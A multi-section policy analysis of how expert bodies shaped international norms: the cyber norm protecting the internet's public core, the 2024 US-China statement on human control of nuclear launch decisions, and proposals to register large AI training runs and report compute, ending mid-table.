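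The *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017) states the norm in one 41-word sentence. Under the norm, neither governments nor anyone else should carry out, or knowingly permit, activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the internet's public core. The sentence began with "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which the commission dropped from the 2019 version.

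The norm covers only intentional damage, so an accident isn't a breach. The commission explained that "general availability" refers to effects on the general population, so a government can support the norm and still conduct smaller operations. An intelligence agency that copies traffic from a cable without interrupting it has probably not broken the norm. Broeders reads the wording as an allowance for armed forces and intelligence services, which use the same protocols as everyone else. In 2015 he had proposed stricter protection, against government intervention of any kind, but his proposal applied only to governments, whereas the commission's norm also applies to private actors.

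### What happened to the wording

On 12 November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration open to governments, companies and civil society. The French foreign ministry's *Paris Call* repeats the commission's formula verbatim from "intentionally" to "Internet" but attaches a different duty to it. Supporters affirm their willingness to work together to "prevent" such damage, without promising to refrain from causing it.

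The other norms had mixed fortunes:

| What the commission asked for | Closest wording in the Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Do not damage the public core | Prevent such damage |
| Do not disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections | Strengthen the capacity to prevent foreign interference in elections |
| Do not tamper with products during development or production | Strengthen the security of products through their supply chain |
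| Do not turn the public's devices into botnets | None |
| States: set up an open process for deciding when to disclose software flaws, normally in favour of disclosure | General encouragement of coordinated disclosure |
| Developers: limit serious flaws and fix them promptly | Strengthen the security of products through their life cycle |
| States: require basic cyber hygiene, such as routine protective measures | Support cyber hygiene for all actors |
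| Private actors: no offensive operations; states: prevent them | Take steps to prevent private actors from hacking back |

The commission claimed in *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) that the Paris Call contained six of its norms, and gave five examples. The claim is fair if covering the same subject counts as containing a norm. But the Paris Call mostly dropped the rules that would have restricted intelligence agencies, or turned them into general advice. A government could support it and still plant a weakness in a product, take over home routers or keep a software flaw secret for its own use. The botnet norm was the least successful. It was also missing from the norms that states had already accepted at the UN, and no government appears to have adopted it since.

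The European Union was the first to put the public core into law. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), uses Broeders's words from 2015 to describe the core as the internet's "main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good". Article 5 uses the commission's wording, giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the job of helping with policies on "sustaining the general availability or integrity of the public core". The commission overstated this in *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* when it announced that the law contained a clear commitment to protect the core. The article gives an agency some advisory work but does not forbid governments from doing anything, and the Act leaves defence and national security to the member states. The Act's future is also uncertain, since the European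 Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) would repeal it. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, dates that proposal to 20 January.

The UN talks dropped more of the wording. Two groups were at work there, an Open-ended Working Group for all member states and a closed Group of Governmental Experts with 25 members. The Working Group's report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021), expresses concern about malicious activity affecting the "general availability or integrity of the Internet". The sentence also mentions trust in electoral processes, but it omits the words "public core" and is part of a description of threats, so it doesn't require states to act. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) describes how states reached consensus only by splitting the draft and moving proposals without universal support into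 a separate summary by the chair.

The expert group went somewhat further in its report that year. In a commentary on an existing UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure, it accepted that "critical infrastructure" may cover technical infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability or integrity. It also gave electoral processes as an example. The experts thus placed two of the commission's subjects under a prohibition that states had already accepted. This may be the most useful development for the public core at the UN, although the report never uses that name.

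### Why governments could use it

The existing prohibition dates from 2015, when an earlier UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Among other things, states should not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and should protect the supply chain for digital products and encourage people to report software flaws. The commission looked for gaps in this list. It argued, for instance, that many people understand critical infrastructure as power, banking and communications, so it was unclear whether the norm covered the internet's core. A diplomat could therefore present the commission's text as a clarification, which is much easier to accept than a new obligation.

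The commission also had good timing. The next UN expert group broke up without a report in 2017, apparently over how international law, especially the law of war, applies to cyberspace. The American and Cuban members each published a statement on why it had failed. During the gap that followed, the commission was producing new texts when governments that wanted to continue the talks had few to discuss. In late 2018 Russia and the United States sponsored rival resolutions, and the General Assembly passed both, which created two groups working on nearly the same subject.

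The norm was easy to copy because its text was short. Drafters could put the phrase "general availability or integrity" into a declaration, a statute or a UN report without the commission's long definition. They could also take only the part they liked, as the French did when they kept the description of the damage but changed the verb before it.

Governments that had supported the commission then brought its work into official meetings. The Dutch and French foreign ministers and David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, helped present the final report in Paris in November 2019, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*. A few weeks later, Koh chaired the UN Working Group's consultation with companies, academics and civil society. Some commissioners had also worked within the UN process. Kaljurand, for example, had been Estonia's member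 of two UN expert groups, including the one that wrote the eleven norms.

By February 2021, 79 states supported the Paris Call, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*. But the United States, Russia and China, the governments most able to damage the public core, did not join at its launch. Of the three, only the United States joined later, in November 2021.

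### Rules without a means of checking

All eight norms are voluntary, and none comes with verification. The commission admitted that norms have little effect unless violations have consequences, and that past attempts at enforcement had limited success. Its remedy was attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack and convincing others of the finding. It wanted common methods for collecting evidence and faster decisions within governments. But it also said that attribution between states is often a political act, with no agreed standard of proof.

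As with underground tests, detection is easier than identification. Engineers can often tell that traffic has been diverted or that a cable has stopped working, but not always why. According to Broeders, most diversions of traffic through false routing announcements are unintentional, and the norm applies only to intentional damage. A government's intentions would be hard to measure with any instrument.

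State behaviour since 2021 is therefore hard to judge. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia. One could call the attack a breach, because the commission's definition covers wireless communications that serve the public, but one could equally argue that it was not, because the internet as a whole kept working.

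The botnet norm offers clearer examples. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. It said Chinese state hackers had been using the routers, which China denied. The following month it announced a similar operation against Russian military intelligence. If the accusations are correct, both states broke the norm, though neither had agreed to it.

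There is no well-known case since 2021 of a state deliberately bringing down the public core on a large scale. This is weak evidence that the norm works, because most governments depend on the core themselves and would have reason to leave it alone even without the norm. Broeders noted in 2021 that such attacks had never reached their full potential, so the restraint may well be older than the norm.

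The UN continued to discuss the subject through a second Working Group, which met from 2021 until July 2025, the month of the United Nations' *Draft Final Report* (2025). States then agreed by consensus to replace the group with a permanent Global Mechanism on digital technology and international security. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats this as perhaps the group's most significant achievement, alongside a directory of government contacts. It is unclear whether the new mechanism has used the commission's norms. They have official standing there only through the phrases that the 2021 reports absorbed. The commission can't promote them itself because its secretariat closed after December 2021.

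### A Dutch idea

The idea of the public core predates the commission. Broeders set it out in a 2015 study for the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government. In 2017 the Netherlands included protection of the core in its International Cyber Strategy. The Dutch government was also helping to fund the commission, which made the public core the subject of its first norm in November 2017. The commission's final report names Broeders as an early proponent.

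This sequence fits a sceptical account in which the Dutch foreign ministry already had a policy and paid for an international panel that proposed the same policy with more prestigious backing. The panel wasn't quite a trial balloon, because the Dutch supported the idea openly, and nothing suggests that the ministry dictated the text. But Dutch diplomats would probably have promoted the public core anyway, and it might have reached the European law and the UN discussions without the commission.

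The wording suggests the opposite. Broeders's 2015 formula does not contain "intentionally and substantially", and the phrase "general availability or integrity" appears in the commission's call earlier than in the Paris Call, the European Act or the UN reports. The Act is particularly good evidence because it contains both formulas, which suggests that its drafters used both texts or later texts derived from them. The commission seems to have made a Dutch proposal acceptable to more governments by narrowing it.

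The commission's claims to the other norms are weaker. The US government had designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, sixteen months before the commission's norm on elections. It had also published a process for deciding when to disclose software flaws, which the commission cited as a model. The commission published its Singapore norms in the same month as the Paris Call. French officials, whose ministry was a partner of the commission, may have seen the drafts, but the two groups may also have drawn on ideas already in circulation.

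### The four questions

Dutch officials raised the public core themselves, but officials could not as easily have supplied what the commission did, which was co-authors from 16 countries and engineers who could explain what an attack on the routing system would break. This help was more useful than usual while the UN talks were stalled. The commission did not produce an agreement between rivals. In 1962 Khrushchev took up a text that Soviet scientists had signed, but there is no comparable sign that the Chinese and Russian commissioners brought their governments closer to the norm.

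The text named who must refrain from what, which makes it better than a general call for cooperation. It was less clear about what counts as a breach, because nobody had said how much damage is substantial. The commission defended some vagueness, arguing that very precise norms make consensus harder and leave gaps. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a declaration, but it would give an inspector very little basis for judging whether a breach had occurred.

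No working method existed for checking compliance with the norms, and the commission did not claim to have one. It recommended that independent organisations collect and publish information on violations. These records could embarrass a government but couldn't settle a dispute over who was responsible. The lack of verification probably made the norms easier to adopt, since no government had to let in inspectors or reveal how it knew about an attack.

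Governments adopted the wording in a declaration, a law and two UN reports, a better record than that of the sealed seismic stations. Each time, they also made the rule less demanding, for example by reducing it to a promise to cooperate or a task for an agency. The commission very likely shaped the language, but the evidence that it changed what any state does in cyberspace is much weaker.

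## Human control of nuclear weapons: US-China expert talks and the 2024 leaders' statement

At their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had reached the same view in an unofficial dialogue on AI that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had run with Tsinghua University since 2019. Some participants believe their talks made the leaders' agreement possible. The talks may well have helped, but they weren't needed to come up with the principle, because the US government had adopted it by 2022 and publicly sought a global accord on it in 2023.

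### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue began at a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. After a session on AI governance, Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security together, according to Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), who spoke at the public Brookings event *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The teams first met in October 2019, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, funded the meetings, which took place in third countries, or online during the pandemic. By 2025 Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official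 under Biden, led the American team.

For the first few years the participants published nothing about the dialogue. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service and may cut corners themselves to keep up. A memo from Chinese experts describing the same failures gives them less reason to do so.

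The participants began discussing nuclear weapons through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, wrote short scenarios for the group so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Her first scenario included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for the subject and found that it was. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to understand how an AI-enabled mistake in a conventional war might escalate. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the machine can.

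In spring 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* disclosed the two teams' shared understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight.

By then the teams were also writing a glossary. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". The teams compared the definitions their governments had already published instead of writing compromise ones, so that readers could see where the two governments differed. Xiao said they had been encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The first part of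 the AI glossary appeared in August 2024, and by June 2026 there were three reports on terminology.

### Deniability and trial balloons

In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, gave two reasons why a government might want one. Officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every problem, so they depend on outsiders to work through the details. Governments also have "total deniability" about the results, so they can adopt part of an idea or drop it without being accused of breaking a promise.

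Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She recalled in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that the administration floated ideas in Track II meetings about how the military talks that China had suspended in 2022 might resume, at what level and on which topics. It then negotiated over these ideas in official channels. At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks.

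This is almost a textbook trial balloon. If Washington had made a formal offer and Beijing had refused it, both governments would have had a public position to defend. A retired general or a professor can ask the same question informally without that risk, and the answer still helps officials decide what to offer. Beran's account is better evidence than most claims about Track II because she worked in the government that floated the ideas. She now has some stake in the matter as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several such dialogues.

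Edelman and Beran describe different ways that dialogues help officials, though. Edelman's experts develop ideas that busy officials would not have reached. In Beran's example, the officials already knew what they wanted and needed a safe way to test it, so the dialogue could succeed even if the experts contributed no new ideas. Deniability also makes such help harder to trace later.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

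The leaders signed no joint document in Lima, but each government published its own account of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both. In the White House version, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's version of the sentence differs only in using "stressed" instead of "affirmed", which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording in advance. The sentence appears in a passage about AI in both versions, at the end of the Chinese passage and in the middle of the American one, but it doesn't mention AI.

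According to the White House, the leaders also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese version includes neither point, even though Beijing often uses similar language about military AI. The commitment on nuclear weapons was therefore the only one on military AI that both governments published.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement before. He also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to endorse a text with the same principle at a conference in Seoul and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan wouldn't speak for Beijing and said only that the two governments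 now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation". In a television interview the following month, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S.* (2026), he said it took "nearly a year". Either figure means the negotiation began around the time of the Woodside summit. He explained that the Chinese were generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Agreeing would also mean breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

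### Did the experts make it possible?

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* likewise says that five years of discussions in Brookings' own dialogue laid the groundwork. Kahl was more careful at the 2025 event, saying that the experts had agreed on the aim of human control and that the two presidents had "endorsed this principle".

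The sequence of public events makes the strong version of the claim difficult to accept:

| Date | Governments | Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | First round |
| 2022 | The US adopts the principle as official policy | |
| June 2023 | Sullivan seeks a global accord on it | |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi approve official AI talks, but make no nuclear statement | |
| Spring 2024 | Negotiations on the statement are under way | Brookings publishes the experts' shared understanding |
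| August 2024 | Sullivan visits Beijing | The first part of the glossary appears |
| September 2024 | China declines to endorse the Seoul text | |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree on the principle | |

American officials could voice the idea themselves. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported on the 2023 speech in which Sullivan proposed that AI should never be able to authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. Washington could hardly deny the idea after that, so the principle doesn't fit Beran's example. The experts kept their discussions private for years, so they may have agreed on the principle well before 2024. That privacy helped them talk, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether they agreed on it before their governments did.

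The dialogue's glossary seems unlikely to have led to the progress on nuclear decisions, although Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, said at the 2025 event that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary appeared in August 2024, at least half a year into the negotiations, and the leaders' sentence is in plain language that relies on none of the first six terms. The work on vocabulary may matter more if the two governments later try to define what human control involves.

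The dialogue more plausibly helped by preparing the Chinese side. Xiao said that more than 20 Chinese experts had contributed to the project and met among themselves between rounds. CISS also does research that the Chinese foreign ministry commissions. When the Americans raised the principle, Chinese diplomats could therefore have consulted people who had been thinking about it for up to five years. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese experts who had come to support the principle themselves would have been well placed to reassure their government. However, no Chinese official seems to have confirmed that this happened, and China declined the Seoul text months after the experts' view became public.

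The dialogue explains the timing of the statement least well. Biden was about to leave office, and this was his last meeting with Xi. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), an official said the administration had been working towards the meeting since Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August. An approaching summit gives officials a deadline, which an academic dialogue can't do.

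Sullivan describes the agreement as the product of official diplomacy. He calls Track II talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments, and he doesn't mention them when he explains how the sentence came about. He and Shanahan each emphasise the channel they knew best, and each has an interest in doing so, since Sullivan was the senior American in the official channel. Both channels may have helped, but Shanahan's "only" goes well beyond the available evidence.

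### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The official AI talks in Geneva, six months before Lima, achieved very little. Four people who attended described the meeting in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames the mismatch between the two delegations. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in its dialogue, blamed poor preparation, calling the meeting "shambolic" and saying that each side had come with its own expectations about the agenda. Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but says the delegations identified areas of risk that needed more work.

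Participants also disagree about why the Chinese delegation was so dismissive. Sullivan thinks the Chinese government cared less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so saw loss of control as a rather abstract worry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed.

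The Brookings-Tsinghua participants had the same disagreement. At the 2025 event, Hass said the Chinese team had been more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu didn't expect the current technical approach to lead to AGI, while Xiao said some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. The teams could continue without settling the question because they had agreed on the purpose of the dialogue. Xiao listed this agreement among the dialogue's main lessons.

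Little of this experience seems to have reached the delegations in Geneva. In the weeks before the meeting, Brookings publicly suggested topics for it, including unintended military escalation and AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids. If the dialogue had prepared the two governments as well as its supporters believe, they would probably have at least agreed on an agenda. The Geneva talks also covered a far wider subject than the Lima sentence, which dealt with one narrow proposition and didn't require either government to settle the argument over chips.

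### Why the statement was cheap

Neither leader had to give up anything he was known to want. The principle was already American policy, and Sullivan didn't think anyone was about to abandon it. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) pointed out a few days later that the statement isn't binding. There is no sign that either country changed how it operates its nuclear forces as a result.

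The statement has no means of verification either. Sullivan told PBS that it is much easier to count missiles and warheads than to determine what an AI system can do. Checking the Lima principle would be harder still, because an inspector would need to see the software and procedures a country uses to receive warnings and send launch orders, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

The leaders also did not define control. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data, reports incoming missiles with 98 per cent confidence and recommends a launch within six minutes. A president who reads the report and gives the order has complied with the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision, but had no time to find out whether the missiles were real. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that AI at the strategic level is more than a matter of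 "controlling the button", because it can enter a command system at many points and in many ways. It may also shorten the time leaders have to decide.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) writes that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. This is broader than the leaders' Lima sentence, which covers only the decision. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. That seems a fair criticism of the Lima sentence, which rules out the case that governments were already least likely to allow.

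The agreement required some political concessions from China, which had to accept an American initiative and adopt a position that Russia opposed. It took about a year to agree on a single sentence, which suggests these concessions were difficult. Even a promise that requires little now may become more valuable with time. Schneider argued at the 2025 event that the important question is when leaders will believe AI is good enough to make large strategic decisions. If they ever do, an existing commitment between presidents might make them hesitate to act on that belief.

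### Proposals for going further

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, has the most developed proposal in the Tsinghua collection. He suggests first encouraging other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle and taking it to the United Nations. The two countries might then extend it to other strategic weapons, with Track II participants discussing which ones to include.

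He would also make the principle more specific by having experts break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps of deployment and decision, and look for the risks AI creates at each one. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and notes that AI may have benefits there. The governments would therefore need to agree on red lines for particular uses. In the satellite warning example, they might let AI sort the data but forbid it to recommend a launch. Such a rule would forbid something a military might want to do, so it would be much more useful than the Lima sentence and much harder to negotiate.

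Sun is cautious about how soon this could happen. He expects secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification to limit what the governments will disclose about nuclear forces, and he advises them to build on agreed principles before starting military dialogue or technical cooperation. Qi suggests that they might eventually share some testing practices and safety information about military AI. He also notes that each country has its own position to start from. A Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and China's official papers call for military AI to remain under human control.

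On the American side, Sullivan wants the two presidents to build on the Lima statement at later summits. Industry insiders have advised the Trump administration to seek more deals like it, each aimed at a specific risk, rather than one sweeping agreement. The official dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 could take up either suggestion.

### The four questions

Officials could raise the idea of human control over nuclear weapons themselves, and American officials did so publicly before the leaders negotiated over it. The most the dialogue added was probably Chinese experts who had reached the same conclusion under their own names, which American officials could not supply. Beran's story about the military talks is a better argument for unofficial channels than the nuclear statement is, because in that case officials needed somewhere to test their terms.

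Both presidents command nuclear forces, so they are the ones who have to act on the Lima sentence, but it is much less clear what would count as a breach. Formally giving a machine the authority to launch would be a breach. However, a government could let AI shape nearly everything a president sees before deciding whether to launch and still claim to have kept its word.

There was no working way to check compliance with the agreement between Biden and Xi, and nobody seems to have proposed one as part of it. This probably made the agreement easier to reach, because the two leaders didn't have to negotiate the number of inspections. Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted some monitoring of underground tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

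Both governments adopted the principle of human control at the highest level and in nearly identical words, a clearer success than the sealed seismic stations or the cyber norms. The evidence that the experts contributed is weaker. It comes mainly from participants and their institutions. Some of the participants once held high office, but none has described the dialogue changing a negotiator's position. Khrushchev, by contrast, named the Pugwash conference in his letter to Kennedy.

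## Registering large training runs and reporting computing power

At the first IDAIS meeting, in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to make developers register their most capable AI models. The US government had already ordered companies to report very large training runs before the scientists' statement came out, so it didn't need them to suggest the idea. The dialogue added the signatures of Chinese scientists. Several governments now require some form of reporting, but each collects the information for its own use, and no government is known to have agreed to declare its training runs to a rival.

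### From Oxford to Beijing

The scientists met at Ditchley Park in October and released their statement on the 31st. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Berkeley research centre that helped hold the meeting, includes the text in English and Chinese. The signatories recommended that anyone who creates, sells or uses a model whose capabilities exceed a certain threshold should have to register it, even if the model is an open-source copy or a derivative of another. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of leading developers' security and models. Developers would have to share their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests. The predictions are a useful requirement because wrong ones would show that a developer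 doesn't understand its own system.

A capability threshold is hard to apply before training, though, because developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it, and by then they have done most of the training. A government that wants advance notice of a dangerous model needs a threshold that developers can apply before they start.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the Beijing statement of March 2024, the scientists asked for immediate domestic registration of "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Developers can register a run before it begins because they have to plan their compute in advance to buy or rent the chips. The scientists wanted registration to give governments "levers" to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models.

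In Beijing, the scientists dropped some of the Oxford requests, including the monitoring of data centres and the audits of developers. The only audit in the Beijing text is an international audit of each country's regulations, and its result would determine whether the country kept its access to global markets. The scientists also dropped the explicit reference to open-source copies. A rule covering those copies would have been very hard to enforce. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) on several websites within a week.

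Neither statement gives a number for its thresholds. The English version of the Oxford text refers to models above the threshold, while the Chinese version refers to AI systems. A single model can run inside hundreds of systems, so an official drafting a law would have to choose which of the two it covers.

### A paper, an order and a statement

Three months before the Oxford meeting, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers register and report to regulators. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that regulators need to understand an industry to oversee it, and could learn about AI through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblowers. As a first way to identify the models that mattered, they suggested selecting those trained with a very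 large amount of compute. A footnote gave 10²⁶ operations as an example, perhaps more than anyone had used until then.

President Biden used the same number in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about current and planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to describe how they protected the training and the weights, and report the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

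The Oxford statement came out the next day. The scientists had met earlier in the month and could have spoken to American officials first, but nothing suggests that they did, and the proposal and the number had both been in print since July. The number's reappearance in the order is only modest evidence that the paper influenced it, because officials looking for a round figure above the largest existing models could easily have chosen 10²⁶ themselves.

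The dialogue probably took the idea from the paper. Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the paper and signed the Oxford statement. Two other signatories, Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did the paper's lead author. Governments may have influenced the Beijing wording. Between the two IDAIS meetings, the US government set a threshold measured in compute and EU negotiators agreed on another, and the scientists added compute to their text after that.

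The dialogue's main contribution was therefore its endorsement. The Oxford signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. A Chinese official could consider registration on their recommendation without appearing to copy an American president. The scientists also brought the idea to people it would affect. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that they met executives in Beijing, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

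### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

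training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of the 10²⁶ in Biden's order, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission but would not have had to report the training run to the US government. A model of the same size would need to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

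Biden's threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training uses perhaps a third of the maximum, so five weeks is more realistic. The rule therefore covered sites where a company could complete a reportable run fairly quickly. But it applied only to machines in a single data centre, so a developer could have stayed below the threshold by linking smaller clusters in two data centres.

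Compute appeals to regulators because it requires physical chips, which come from a few suppliers and which outsiders can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter". More training compute usually makes a model more capable, which may make it more dangerous, so a large run is a reason to look more closely. The size of a run doesn't prove that a model is dangerous or safe.

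### How a threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with a run of

10²⁶ / (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below even the EU's threshold. A model that governments thought worth reporting in 2023 could then be trained in 2026 without any compute threshold in the present laws applying to it.

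Business critics have the opposite complaint. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, because more companies can afford a run of a given size as chips get cheaper. But efficient models can also fall below the threshold, and governments can't fix both problems by changing it, since lowering it to catch more of those models would also catch more small companies.

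Both the EU's law and Biden's order gave officials the power to revise the number. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators might need to do this every couple of months. That would be difficult in one country and much harder in a treaty, where each change would need the consent of rivals who might gain or lose by it. One proposal in their review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the number.

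Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. In this later stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. Generating them takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and learning from them takes three times as much. Adding the original training brings the total to 10²⁶, so a model that was well below the American threshold after its first stage of training reaches it months later without growing.

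National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer, as well as initial training. This is harder to avoid than a rule that counts only the first stage, but someone has to keep a running total over the model's life and decide which experiments belong in it.

Inference compute, which a model uses after training, is even harder to account for in a compute threshold. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question. This adds nothing to the training total, so two companies with identical models could have very different capabilities if one can afford to run its model for far longer. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether thresholds should count inference. If they did, an old model might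 cross the threshold simply because many people used it.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel advising California's governor recommended in November 2026 requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Such a rule could reveal that a company was using its models to build their successors, whatever the size of its individual training runs.

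### The laws at the end of 2026

Five sets of rules show how far governments have gone:

| Rules | What triggers them | What the government learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ per second | Planned runs, security, test results, location of clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ | That a model has reached the threshold or will reach it | Duty in force since August 2025 |
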